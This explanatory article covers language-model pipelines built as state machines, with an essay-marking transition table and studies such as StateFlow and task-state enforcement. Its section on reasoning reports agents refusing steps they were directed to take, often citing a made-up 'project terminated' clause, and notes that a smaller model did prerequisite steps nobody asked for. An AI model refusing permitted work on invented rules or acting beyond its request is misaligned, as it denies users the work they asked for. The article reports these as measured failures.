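# Pipelines of prompted language models built as state machines: how they work and how they fail

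## What a pipeline of prompted language models is

A pipeline of prompted language models is a program that splits a task into steps and gives most of them to a language model, one call at a time. Each call has its own written instructions, called a prompt, and usually works on text from an earlier call. Developers build such pipelines to analyse documents, translate software between programming languages, write research reports and grade student work. Splitting the task this way helps because a model tends to follow a narrow instruction better than a broad one, and people can look at the text that passes between the steps. But each step depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can reach the final result.

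### A single call

A language model continues text. The caller, usually a program, sends it instructions and the material to work on. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, appends it, and repeats until the reply is complete. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average at about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude, the company's family of models.

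*Temperature* sets how randomly the model picks each token. At zero it takes the most likely token each time, and higher values let it pick less likely ones. In *AI Chains*, an early paper on linking calls together, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) used 0.7 for steps that brainstorm ideas and 0 for steps that sort things into categories. Developers can no longer count on being able to set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave it out of requests, and some values make the request fail.

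The model retains nothing between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a mathematical function that maps a prompt to an answer without changing the model's parameters. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because the software around it resends the earlier messages with every new one. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as independent and stateless, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* has developers send the full history each time. According to *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), the software around a coding assistant also reassembles the whole context on every call, including old results that nobody will refer to again.

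Anthropic is testing a partial exception, a "thread" in which its servers keep the conversation and the caller sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. The model still works only from the text of the conversation. A caller can even write the model's side of an earlier exchange, and the model will continue from it.

### One call working on another's output

A program passes work from one call to the next mostly by copying text. It inserts the first call's output into a blank in the second call's prompt and sends the result. The second call gets nothing else from the first. If the first call summarizes a long document, the second receives only the summary unless the program also includes the document in its prompt.

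Wu and colleagues called this *chaining*, and their main example shows its benefit. They had a paragraph of blunt feedback naming three problems with a man's presentation skills, and they wanted a friendly version with concrete suggestions for each. A single prompt produced a rather impersonal paragraph that did not cover all three. Their chain used the same model for three steps. The first split the feedback into a list of problems, the second suggested remedies for each problem separately, and the third combined everything into one paragraph, which was noticeably better than the single prompt's.

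They then had 20 people each do one of two writing tasks twice, once with chaining and once without, and reported better results with chaining about 82% of the time. Participants could edit the text between steps, so the figure applies to people working with a chain, not to a chain running alone. The model was LaMDA, a 2021 Google system far weaker than today's models.

### Marking an exam essay

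Take an exam essay of a page or so, and a mark scheme that lists what earns marks. A pipeline to mark it could have four parts:

- EXTRACT lists the points that the student made.
- MATCH compares those points with the mark scheme.
- SCORE awards the marks.
- CHECK looks over the result and then accepts the mark, returns the essay to MATCH, or sends it to a person.

Each of these is a *stage*, one step of the pipeline with its own instructions. The list that goes from EXTRACT to MATCH is a *hand-off*, the text or data that one stage passes to the next. A *gate* is a check between two stages that can stop, correct or send back a hand-off. It need not involve a model. For example, a few lines of ordinary code could reject any output from MATCH that cites a criterion missing from the mark scheme.

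CHECK is a *reviewer*, a stage that accepts or rejects another stage's work and may trigger a revision. SCORE is a *judge*, a language model whose grade or verdict is the end product. Researchers often use "judge" for both, but a poor judge gives a wrong mark, while a poor reviewer accepts a wrong mark from another stage. The pipeline is a state machine because it is always in one of a few fixed states and moves between them by stated rules.

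Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens at once, enough for well over a thousand such essays, and one prompt could easily ask for all four steps. The reasons to split the steps are to improve accuracy and to have something to inspect when a student disputes the mark.

*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a real grader much like this, with two stages. The first finds the parts of an answer that matter for the mark scheme and records them in named fields, such as whether the student drew a valid conclusion and how many improvements to an experiment they proposed. The second assigns the score from that record, with the original answer and the mark scheme also in its prompt.

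Wang and colleagues compared the pipeline with a single prompt on 6,656 student answers. They measured agreement with human markers on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and larger disagreements are penalised more heavily. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the pipeline raised agreement on short English answers from 0.540 to 0.629. With the open model Llama 3.1 70B, it lowered agreement on biology answers from 0.704 to 0.660. The biology mark scheme only required counting key elements, and they suspect that errors in the extraction step outweighed any benefit from the extra structure on such a simple task.

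Some pipelines also use ordinary code for work a model could do. In the pipeline of *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the model decides whether an answer meets each criterion and explains why. Code then adds up the marks, because models are prone to arithmetic errors when they produce a total directly.

### The common patterns

In December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, who had worked with dozens of teams building such systems, described five arrangements in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. Others adopted the list, including the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, whose *Agentic patterns* has sample code for all five.

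The simplest pipeline is the *chain*, in which each call processes the output of the one before. EXTRACT, MATCH and SCORE form a chain, and a developer can put gates between them. In Cloudflare's sample, one model call writes marketing copy and a second rates it. The code then requests a rewrite if the copy lacks a call to action or rates below 7 out of 10 for clarity or emotional appeal.

A *router* first sorts inputs by kind and sends each kind to a different place. An exam board might send essays to the four stages above, mathematical proofs to prompts written for proofs, and multiple-choice sheets to a plain program. This only helps if the sorting is accurate, because an essay sent to the proof prompts gets the wrong instructions from then on.

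*Parallel calls* run at the same time, and a later step combines their results. The calls can divide the work, with one marking an essay's argument and another its use of evidence, or they can repeat it, with several marking the same essay. The system in *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the work. Three independent calls each draft a grade, and a supervisor model merges the drafts, gives zero for unanswered tasks and flags inconsistencies for a person to resolve. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) has a variant in which two copies of OpenAI's o3-mini grade a proof and a third picks the better grade and feedback.

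With an *orchestrator and workers*, a model decides what the subtasks are. Suppose the exam paper is unfamiliar and mixes an essay with a map and some tables of data. An orchestrator would read the paper, write a brief for each part, send each brief to a worker call and combine the results. The structure resembles parallel calls, except that the developer does not know the subtasks in advance. Anthropic gives the example of a change to a large program, where the number of files to edit depends on the request.

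The last pattern pairs a *generator with an evaluator*. One call produces something, another criticises it, and the first tries again. CHECK sending an essay back to MATCH is one such loop. These loops need a stopping rule. Cloudflare's translation sample stops when the evaluator gives at least 8 out of 10 and three yes-or-no checks pass, or after three rounds regardless. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) warns that without a stopping rule, the evaluator keeps finding minor faults, the generator keeps adjusting, and the cost keeps rising long after the quality has levelled off.

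### Workflows and agents

Schluntz and Zhang also drew a distinction that much of the field now uses. In a *workflow*, code written in advance fixes the paths the work can take, whereas in an *agent*, the model directs its own process and chooses which tools to use. The software developer Simon Willison had complained that people use "agent" as though everyone shared their definition, but he wrote at the time, in a note on *Building effective agents*, that he could live with this one.

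The essay pipeline is a workflow, even though its CHECK state uses a model, because the model's verdict selects one of three exits that a programmer wrote. An agent would get the essay, the mark scheme and perhaps a search tool, with an instruction to mark the essay. It would choose its own steps, so it might reread the essay twice, look up past papers, or skip the mark scheme.

The distinction between workflows and agents is less clean than the definitions suggest. Anthropic lists orchestrators as workflows, although an orchestrator makes up its own subtasks, which fits awkwardly with a path fixed in advance. By March 2026 Anthropic was describing workflows whose steps are agents. It compared them to an assembly line where skilled workers make decisions at each station but someone else has laid out the line. There is separate evidence on how much of the path to leave to the model.

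The company's advice on whether to build a pipeline has been fairly steady. In 2024 it recommended finding the simplest solution and adding complexity only when needed. Its 2026 guidance more specifically recommends first putting all the steps into a single agent's prompt, splitting them up only if that proves unreliable, and keeping the single agent's results as a baseline.

Part of the reason is that pipelines become outdated as models improve. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a system for building software from a planner, a generator and an evaluator, which shared work through files. On one test, building a program for making video games, the pipeline cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the pipeline's game could be played. The first version, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, divided the job into short rounds with an evaluation after each. When Opus 4.6 came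 out, the engineer dropped the rounds and kept one evaluation at the end, because the newer model could work coherently through the whole job without them. This is one engineer's account of a few runs, but it seems right that the software around a model encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that those assumptions become outdated. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes the same point.

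### Where the practice came from

Wu and colleagues took the idea of splitting a task into steps from crowdsourcing, where people had long broken large jobs into small ones that online workers could do separately. Find-Fix-Verify, a scheme for editing text, had some workers find problems, others fix them and others check the fixes. Errors that cascade from one step into later ones were already a known problem in crowdsourcing.

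To adapt the idea to models, Wu and colleagues reviewed 73 published demonstrations of what language models could do and identified eight basic operations, including classifying, rewriting, extracting information and splitting a text into points. Their interface displayed the chain as a flow chart and let users change the connections between steps. *PromptChainer* (2022) is about building chains through visual programming.

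Straight chains are awkward when work has to go back a step or wait for a person. Later frameworks, such as the software library LangGraph, represent a pipeline as a graph, with stages as points and permitted moves as lines between them. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya's survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a practical shift toward this approach, in which developers specify the moves between states and models make the local decisions. Such a system is easier to debug, can save its progress, and can pause for human approval.

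All of the patterns are in use today. For document analysis, separate calls can extract themes, assess tone and verify facts in parallel before another step combines the results. Research reports suit an orchestrator that sends workers to search different sources. Code translation suits a loop, because a program can test the translated code and send any failures back to the model.

*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a marking pipeline for the Higher School Certificate, the school-leaving qualification of New South Wales, Australia. The pipeline links each question to the official syllabus, writes marking criteria for that question, and then marks the answer. Between the first two steps, a gate calculates what share of the expected learning outcomes the selected skills and concepts cover. If the share is too low, the pipeline re-ranks or discards the selection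 before writing the criteria. The pipeline marks practice answers on Studitory, a study platform that had over 5,700 registered students at the time of the project. Xu and colleagues did not design it for the official exams, which put formal accountability and human authority first.

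## Writing the pipeline as a state machine

A developer who writes the essay pipeline as a state machine has to decide, before the first essay arrives, what happens if MATCH cites a criterion that is not in the mark scheme, how many times CHECK may send an essay back, and where an essay goes when a call fails. A sketch of the pipeline as EXTRACT, MATCH, SCORE and CHECK leaves these questions open.

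### States, messages and transitions

Several later designs build on a definition from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow* (a different Wu from the one behind *AI Chains*). A StateFlow machine has six parts:

- a set of states, *S*, each standing for a step or a situation, such as writing a database query or recovering from one that failed
- an initial state, *s₀*
- a set of final states, *F*, where the run ends
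- the messages, Γ, which are fixed prompts, model replies and output from tools
- the output functions, Ω, each of which reads the messages so far and produces one new message, by calling a model with its own instructions, running a tool, or adding a fixed piece of text
- a transition function, δ, which takes the current state and the messages so far and returns the next state

The message history is written Γ*, so the transition function has the form δ : S × Γ* → S. A textbook finite state machine is more restricted, because it reads one symbol at a time and chooses its next state from only that symbol and the current state. In StateFlow, two runs in the same state can move to different next states because of something that happened ten steps earlier.

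The algorithm that runs the machine is short:

1. Put the task in the history.
2. Set a counter to zero and make the initial state the current state.
3. If the current state is a final state, stop and return that state and the history.
4. Otherwise, run the state's output functions in order. Append each new message to the history before running the next function, so that a state can first get a command from the model and then execute it.
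5. Give the state and the history to the transition function, and move to the state it returns.
6. If the counter has reached the maximum number of transitions, stop and return the current state and the history. If not, go back to step 3.

As printed, the algorithm never increments the counter, so the limit would never take effect. A working version has to add one on each pass. The calling program also has to check the returned state, because a run that used up its turns returns a history just as a finished run does.

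### Choosing the next state

A transition function can be ordinary code that looks for particular strings in text. For example, Wu, Zhang and colleagues built a machine that answers questions by querying a database, with six states: Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End. Init lists the tables, Observe looks up their columns, Solve writes a query, and Verify has the model judge whether the result answers the question. The machine moves to Error if the database returns an error message, to Verify after a successful query, and to End after a "submit" command.

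Where the text is too varied for that, the developer can send the history to a model and ask, for example, whether the problem is solved. This requires another model call, and code still has to parse the answer.

Rules that match text in a model's output depend on the wording of the prompt. The instructions for Verify tell the model to end a task by writing "Action: submit". If a developer changed this to "Action: finish", a person would see no difference, but the rule that leads to End would stop working. The phrase is an interface, an agreed form that another part of the system depends on. Newer designs still depend on such forms. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a system for keeping agents within a written policy, has the model reason in plain text and then finish with a single block of JSON, a format for named fields, which a program reads to update its record of the task.

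It is easy to get such an interface slightly wrong. In AG2's *StateFlow* (2024), a tutorial for an open-source library, one agent writes code to find research papers, a program runs the code, and another agent summarises the results. After the code has run, the transition function sends the work back to the first agent if the message is exactly "exitcode: 1", and on to the summarising agent otherwise. But in another example in AG2's documentation, the message after a successful run starts with "exitcode: 0 (execution succeeded)" and continues with the code's output. A failure message in the same style would not be exactly "exitcode: 1", so the machine would pass the failure on for summarising.

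The tutorial also suggests a looser match, which checks whether the word "Error" appears in the last message. In a pipeline that fetches research papers, a paper with "Error" in its title would make a successful run look like a failed one.

### The essay pipeline as a transition table

The table below covers the whole essay pipeline. For each state, code checks the conditions from top to bottom and takes the first transition whose condition holds.

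| State | What runs | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXTRACT (initial) | A model lists the student's points | The output is a list with at least one point | MATCH |
| | | Anything else | ERROR |
| MATCH | A model pairs the points with criteria | Every criterion it cites is in the mark scheme | SCORE |
| | | Anything else | ERROR |
| SCORE | A model awards the marks | The mark is a whole number from 0 to the maximum | CHECK |
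| | | Anything else | ERROR |
| CHECK | A model reviews the mark | The verdict is ACCEPT | ACCEPTED |
| | | The verdict is RETURN, with fewer than two returns so far | MATCH |
| | | The verdict is RETURN, after two returns | PERSON |
| | | The verdict is PERSON | PERSON |
| | | Anything else | ERROR |
| ERROR | Code records the failure and where it happened | This is the essay's first or second failure | The state that failed |
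| | | This is its third failure | PERSON |
| ACCEPTED (final) | Nothing | | |
| PERSON (final) | Nothing; a human marker takes over | | |

An essay that CHECK returns twice takes ten model calls, one for EXTRACT and three each for MATCH, SCORE and CHECK. Two retries after errors bring the total to twelve, the maximum for any essay. An overall limit like StateFlow's, set a little above twelve, is still worth having, because an essay can only reach it if there is a bug in the code. Writing out the table also makes a small inefficiency easy to spot. A blank essay has no points to list, so it goes through EXTRACT three times before a person sees it.

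The counters and the note of which state failed are variables stored alongside the state. Programmers call a machine with such variables an *extended* finite state machine. Without these variables, the developer would need separate copies of MATCH, SCORE and CHECK for each number of returns.

*HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, 2026) builds machines like this automatically from written instructions for agents, and its rules are a good guide to what a table should contain. The last rule for every non-final state always applies. A failed operation or output that the program cannot parse leads to a fallback state. Every loop has a counter with a limit, and the whole run has a step limit.

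They also check each machine before it runs. Every state must be reachable from the start and must lead to an end. Any data a state reads must exist on every path into that state. To confirm that a required step cannot be skipped, the checker removes it from the graph and tests whether a successful end is still reachable. With CHECK removed from the essay table, no route leads to ACCEPTED, so the pipeline cannot accept an unreviewed mark. If someone adds a shortcut that sends short answers straight from EXTRACT to SCORE, ACCEPTED is still reachable with MATCH removed, so the skip check fails. The data check fails too, because the list of matches that SCORE reads would not exist on that path.

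This kind of checking depends on fixed rules. In *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era*, Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025) describe both conventional workflows and AI agents as state machines with increasingly sophisticated transition functions. They argue that verification is tractable when the rules are fixed but becomes undecidable when a model can rewrite the machine. Even with fixed rules, the checks cover only the routes between stages, so they cannot detect a SCORE stage that gives a poor essay full marks.

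### When CHECK answers in an unexpected form

Suppose the instructions for CHECK ask for one word, ACCEPT, RETURN or PERSON, and the model instead writes "I cannot accept this mark. RETURN to MATCH." A human reader would understand this, but the pipeline's next step depends on how the developer wrote the rules.

If the code compares the whole reply with the three permitted words and has no rule for anything else, any other reply makes the run fail. Conventional workflow software behaves this way. According to *Choice workflow state*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, its workflow service tries the rules in order and takes the first that fits. If none fits and the developer has not named a default state, the service raises an error. AWS recommends naming one. The error stops work on the essay, but somebody will probably notice it.

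The result is worse if the code treats RETURN and PERSON as special cases and everything else as acceptance, which is how AG2's sample handles exit codes. Because the reply is not exactly RETURN, the pipeline accepts a mark that its reviewer rejected and leaves no sign that anything went wrong. Code that searches the reply for the word "accept", ignoring capitals, makes the same mistake.

In the table above, the reply leads to ERROR and then back to CHECK for another try. The second prompt should include what was wrong with the first reply, since the same prompt may well produce the same fault. After three failures, the essay goes to a person. A default should generally lead to the outcome that does the least harm if it is wrong, and here wasting a few minutes of a marker's time does less harm than giving a wrong grade.

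Forcing the model to choose one of the three words would rule out malformed replies. The pipeline would still need the ERROR state, because calls can time out and stages can produce well-formed output that makes no sense.

### StateFlow's database experiment

The evidence for StateFlow is now mostly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,034 tasks from InterCode, a benchmark in which a model answers questions by writing SQL database commands. The model ran at temperature zero and could interact with the database up to ten times per task. The researchers mainly compared StateFlow with ReAct, which uses one long prompt with worked examples and lets the model decide what to do at each turn.

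With GPT-4-Turbo, StateFlow solved 69.3% of the tasks for $36 in total, while ReAct solved 60.2% for $147. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, StateFlow solved 63.7% for $3.82, and ReAct solved 50.7% for $17.70.

The savings came from shorter prompts. ReAct and StateFlow both took a little over five turns per task with GPT-4-Turbo. But the ReAct program sent its whole 2,043-token prompt, including four worked examples, on every turn. The longest instruction for a StateFlow state was 400 tokens.

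The reason for the higher accuracy is less clear. While designing the states, the researchers had noticed that in ReAct's examples the model guessed a query, which failed, before looking at the tables. So they also tested a ReAct prompt whose examples started with the tables. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, this raised success from 50.7% to 57.7%, so about half of StateFlow's advantage came from a better procedure, which a single prompt could describe just as well. With GPT-4-Turbo, the revised prompt succeeded 57.9% of the time, slightly less than the original, and StateFlow was still well ahead. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining gap came from focused instructions and how much from having code choose the state.

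They then removed one state at a time, using GPT-3.5-Turbo only:

| Version | Tasks solved | Commands that failed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six states | 63.7% | 6.8% | $3.82 |
| Without Verify | 62.3% | 6.0% | $3.68 |
| Without Error | 58.8% | 11.6% | $4.05 |
| Without Observe | 57.8% | 17.0% | $4.64 |

Removing Observe hurt performance the most, even though the instructions for Solve still allowed the model to look up columns. Removing Verify made a difference of about 15 tasks in 1,034. The two states that mattered most, Observe and Error, gave the model information from the database, either the columns or an error message, while Verify mainly had the model reconsider its own work. These results come from one weak model on one benchmark, so they don't support broad conclusions about reviewers. The Error state was most useful on hard questions. Among the tasks StateFlow solved, 20%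 of the hardest passed through Error, compared with 9% of the easy ones.

States also make failures easier to locate. In a separate test on ALFWorld, a text game about moving objects around a house, 15 of 21 failures in one attempt ended in the state for finding and picking up the object. Wu, Zhang and colleagues then added three states, one of which separated finding the object from taking it. Failures in that part of the task fell from 15 to 8, average success rose from 83.3% to 88.8%, and cost fell by 15%.

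### Hierarchical states

The essay table has four rows that read "Anything else → ERROR", and a larger pipeline would have dozens. *SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this repetition by letting states contain other states. A rule that belongs to the outer state applies to everything inside it. A developer could put the four marking stages inside a state called MARKING and write the error rule once. A rule for students who withdraw their essays would also need only one row.

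SHERPA keeps the machine separate from the code for individual actions, so a developer can rearrange the states without rewriting the actions. A rule or a model can choose the next move, and if only one move is possible, the program makes it automatically. One of the machines answers questions about a scene, such as how many metal objects there would be without the spheres. A model first classifies the question. For a counting question, the model then lists the objects that qualify, and code counts them.

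Chen and colleagues compared their machines with a single prompt on three tasks (writing code, naming the classes in a software design, and answering questions about scenes), using five models for each task and at most ten transitions per run. The machines did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons, equally well in one and worse in two, both with GPT-4o. The gains were largest for naming classes, where software engineers have an established procedure for the machine to follow, and averaged 6.6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues report average gains of 3.3 points for code and 2.6 for scene questions, but these leave out the models that gained nothing. With all five models included, the averages are 2.4 and 1.1.

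The state that a backward move returns to can affect how many model calls a pipeline makes. In one machine for writing code, a failed test sent the work back to the start, and the model wrote a new function and new tests. In another, the model wrote the tests first and kept them, so a failure led only to a new function. This roughly halved the number of model calls, with comparable results. The essay table has CHECK return to MATCH, also to save calls. But if EXTRACT missed one of the student's points, repeated returns to MATCH will not recover it.

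*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) raises the more basic objection that designs in the style of StateFlow fix the set of states before a run and cannot add one when something unforeseen happens. SHERPA stores its machines as data, which would permit changes, but Chen and colleagues tested only machines they had drawn up beforehand. For marking essays, an exam board probably wants a fixed set, and unforeseen cases go to PERSON.

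### Using states to limit what the model sees

In StateFlow the history grows with every step, and model performance tends to fall as the input gets longer. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses the state machine to prevent this. The system carries out engineering simulations, such as calculating the stress in a loaded structure, and a run can take more than a thousand model calls.

The simulation follows a plan with many steps. For each step, the model writes a script in a state called GENERATION and tests it in VERIFICATION. If the test fails, it revises the script in REFINEMENT and goes back to VERIFICATION. The model names the next state, and the program checks that the move is permitted.

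Each time the program newly enters one of these states, it discards the conversation and builds a short prompt from files on disk. The prompt contains the current state and position in the plan, the full instructions for the current step, and an inventory of the simulation model's current contents. The name refers to the Markov property, under which the future depends on the past only through the present state. Rebuilding the prompt this way brings the design closer to the textbook state machine than StateFlow is, although the language model can still open the files that record earlier attempts.

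Two further states keep the conversation intact. In ASK_HUMAN, the agent asks the engineer questions, including what to do when a step has failed a fixed number of times. In EXCEPTION, the run pauses after the agent itself fails, and can later resume.

Lei and colleagues ran six benchmark problems three times each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a stronger model played the engineer. In 16 of the 18 runs, the answer was within 10% of the published value. The model entered each working state with about 11,000 tokens of input, and the input stayed below 55,000 tokens whether a run took 507 calls or 1,144. The method kept the input small, but Lei and colleagues did not test a version that kept its full history, so it is unclear whether this is why the runs succeeded.

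The states worked as designed in both failed runs. In one, two steps used mismatched units. The mismatch became apparent only when the model extracted the result, and the attempted repair damaged the simulation beyond recovery. In the other, a stress value had the correct magnitude but the wrong sign. It passed every check, including the engineer's review, and the machine moved to its final state.

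## Who chooses the next step: code, the model, or both

In the essay pipeline, code chooses every step by looking it up in the transition table. A developer could instead paste the table and the essay into one long prompt and ask the model to follow the procedure. The model would then reread the conversation to work out which step it was on and how often it had sent the essay back.

In a middle arrangement, a program outside the model records what has happened, but the model still chooses what to do. In order of increasing force, the program can show the model a checklist, tell it what follows from the record ("this essay has gone back twice, so send it to a person"), or refuse any action that the record rules out. In the engineering system MarkovSim, the model names the next state, and a program checks the move and refuses it if the record rules it out.

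### Following a procedure written in the prompt

Giving the procedure to the model only works if the model can follow it to the end. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with arithmetic, where the steps need no interpretation and a program can check every result. Each prompt contained two numbers and a list of steps that combined two earlier values, such as "S5 = S4 / S2". The model had to carry out the steps in order and report the last value. The researchers generated 55,000 of these problems, 5 to 95 steps long, and gave them to 15 open models at temperature zero.

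On average, the models got 63% of the 5-step problems right and 20% of the 95-step problems. Panda and colleagues report that accuracy also fell by about 24 percentage points on average when steps could reach back seven values instead of one. In the outputs they checked step by step, the fall was smaller, from 32.4% to 22.1%.

Some of the difficulty came from arithmetic. The models had no calculator, repeated multiplication produced numbers with up to 190 digits, and accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. But even on problems where no value reached 100, accuracy fell from 59.6% at 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% at 85 to 95 steps.

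The researchers looked for the first mistake made by each of the ten models that usually wrote out their intermediate values. They checked each value against the model's own earlier values, so that one slip did not make every later step count as wrong. On average, the models got through 88.8% of the steps before their first mistake in 5-step problems and 28.4% in 95-step problems. Arithmetic slips were the most common first mistake at every length, but the share of first mistakes that were errors in following the procedure (using the wrong value, swapping two values or skipping a step) rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as the problems got longer.

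Many other failures produced no readable answer. These made up 28.8% of the wrong results on the shortest problems and 43.1% on the longest. A missing answer is the better kind of failure for a pipeline, because a line of code can detect it. A wrong step is harder to catch, especially since the final answer can still be right, which happened in 12% to 20% of problems for seven of the ten models.

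The averages cover models with very different scores. Two small ones scored close to zero at every length. The two largest, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, got 96.8% and 98.7% right on a narrow set of problems (addition and mixed operations on numbers between 0 and 1), but both got only about 56% on the full benchmark. Panda and colleagues did not test commercial frontier models, tools, or procedures that branch.

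Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, had models work through abstract machines by hand, including finite state machines. None of the 12 models, all from 2024 and 2025, answered more than 42% of the finite-state tasks fully correctly. OpenAI's o3, the best model overall, took about 21 seconds per task, while an ordinary program took less than a thousandth of a second. Current models would surely score higher, but even a model that made no mistakes would be slower and more expensive than code at looking up a row in a transition table.

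### Four ways to use the same record

A developer who keeps the record in a program still has to decide how the program should use it. To measure the effect of that decision, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, held the model, task and rules constant and varied only how the record reached the model.

In the test, the model manages a purchasing project for a user. An opening brief lists the steps, such as selecting a vendor or obtaining an insurance certificate, and their prerequisites. A scripted user then sends 44 messages, asking for steps out of order. Partway through, the user cancels one step and changes the prerequisites of some others. The model must carry out each step once, when the user asks for it, and decline any step that the user has cancelled or that still lacks a prerequisite.

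The record of the project is a small state machine, *G* = (*V*, *E*, σ, α):

- *V* is the set of steps
- *E* is the set of prerequisites, pairs of steps in which the second needs the first
- σ gives each step one of four statuses: to do, blocked, done or cancelled
- α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly asked to have repeated

A separate call to the same model, not a developer, writes this machine by extracting it from the brief, and another call updates it when the user changes the plan. A step counts as done only when the agent produces a *receipt*, a line containing the step's code and the work-order number from the user's latest message. If the agent only writes that the step is finished, the record does not change.

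Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of the agent:

- With the *raw transcript*, the agent has only the brief and the conversation.
- With the *checklist*, a program adds the current status of every step to each user message. This list is always correct, because it comes from the program that generated the project.
- With *directives*, an extra model call (the *matcher*) works out which step the user means. The program looks up its status and adds one line telling the agent what to do, for example that the step is done and it should not repeat it.
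- With *enforcement*, the agent gets the same directive, and the program also refuses to book any work that the record forbids.

A project counts as a success only if the agent handles every request correctly, with nothing repeated, missed or done too early. A program checks this by comparing receipts. The table shows the share of successes among 128 ten-step projects. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.6-35B are open models with 235 billion and 35 billion parameters. "Reasoning" means the model works through the problem in writing before each reply.

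| | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directives | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

This is a strict measure. With the raw transcript, Qwen3-235B handled 91% of individual messages correctly, but only 38% of whole projects were error-free.

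The 0.98 for enforcement mostly measures whether the record is right, and a model needs very little skill to reach it. Zhang and colleagues wrote a trivial program that tried to carry out every request, and it scored 0.99 behind the same gate. The difference between directives and enforcement also depends partly on the scoring. The agent sometimes declined a request but quoted a receipt line in its refusal, which was scored as doing the work. When the researchers stopped penalizing this, the four scores for Qwen3-235B without reasoning became 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98, and the gap between directives and enforcement was no longer statistically significant.

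The same order appeared when Zhang and colleagues replaced the receipt lines with real tools that wrote files. Qwen3-235B scored 0.34, 0.62, 0.96 and 0.98. When the user asked for a blocked step, the smaller model sometimes carried out the missing prerequisites without being asked and then did the step. The gate allowed this because each action was legitimate given the record at that moment. Refusing everything except the step the user had asked for raised success from 0.88 to 0.96.

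### The repeated request

The most common mistake with the raw transcript was repeating finished work. In one project, the agent obtained the delivery insurance certificate at message 15. At message 20, the user mentioned the insurance again and gave a new work-order number, but didn't ask the agent to redo anything. Under the brief, each step happens once, and if the user mentions a finished step, the agent should just confirm that it is done.

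With the raw transcript, the agent booked the work again. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was already marked done and then booked it anyway. With the directive, it confirmed the earlier work and booked nothing.

To find out why, the researchers replayed 248 of these moments and changed one thing at a time. With temperature at zero, Qwen3-235B repeated the work 52 times, and in 42 of those replies it never mentioned that the step was already done. Typically it treated the message as a new order, named the step, confirmed that the prerequisites were complete, and went ahead without checking whether the work was still needed.

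They then sampled eight replies for each moment. The model repeated the work in 21% of them. Adding the checklist cut this to 10%, and a one-line directive in the user's message cut it to 1%. When the directive was in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the conversation) instead, the rate was 9%. Deleting the model's earlier receipt from the conversation raised the rate to 79%.

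The model therefore seems to judge what has been done mostly from its own earlier output. Consistent with this, when Zhang and colleagues had the agent write its own status list, which nobody checked, it succeeded on 70% of the ten-step projects, compared with 55% with the checklist that was always right. Directives still worked better than either list.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning closed most of the gap, as the table shows, but only when the brief stated the rule about doing each step once. An earlier version of the brief left that sentence out. With that version, Qwen3-235B scored 0.29 from the raw transcript even with reasoning, against 0.80 with the sentence. (The two sets of projects also differed slightly in which requests came when.)

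DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, did better still. Reasoning and working from the raw transcript, it completed 16 of 32 projects without the sentence and all 32 with it. This is the study's best evidence for leaving control to the model, but the sample is small, and 32 out of 32 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%.

Reasoning did not improve enforcement, because a gate can stop a wrong action but cannot make the agent take the right one. In 17 cases across the Qwen3-235B tests, the agent declined a step the directive told it to take. Twelve of these came from the reasoning version, and in nine of them the model justified its refusal with a made-up "project terminated" clause.

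### When the record or the matcher is wrong

Because the gate relies on the record, errors in the record cause errors in the result. Across 1,280 projects with Qwen3-235B and enforcement, the agent missed 68 steps it should have done, and the record wrongly listed 35 of them as blocked. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the record, success fell from 0.98 to 0.72 with an average of 0.8 errors per project, and to 0.06 with about 6.5. Most of the damage came from the agent quietly following a wrong directive, such as one saying an unfinished step was already done.

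The matcher can also pick the wrong step. It almost never did in the main test, because the user's messages came from a fixed set of phrases. When another model rewrote the messages, the matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to about 97.6%, mostly because it wrongly matched one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which meant placing the main equipment order. These errors cut success from 1.00 to 0.78 with enforcement and from 0.92 to 0.58 with directives, while agents with only a transcript or a checklist did about as well as before. The matcher was the same model as the agent, but it saw only the list of steps and the latest message, and it picked the wrong step where an agent with the whole conversation understood the request.

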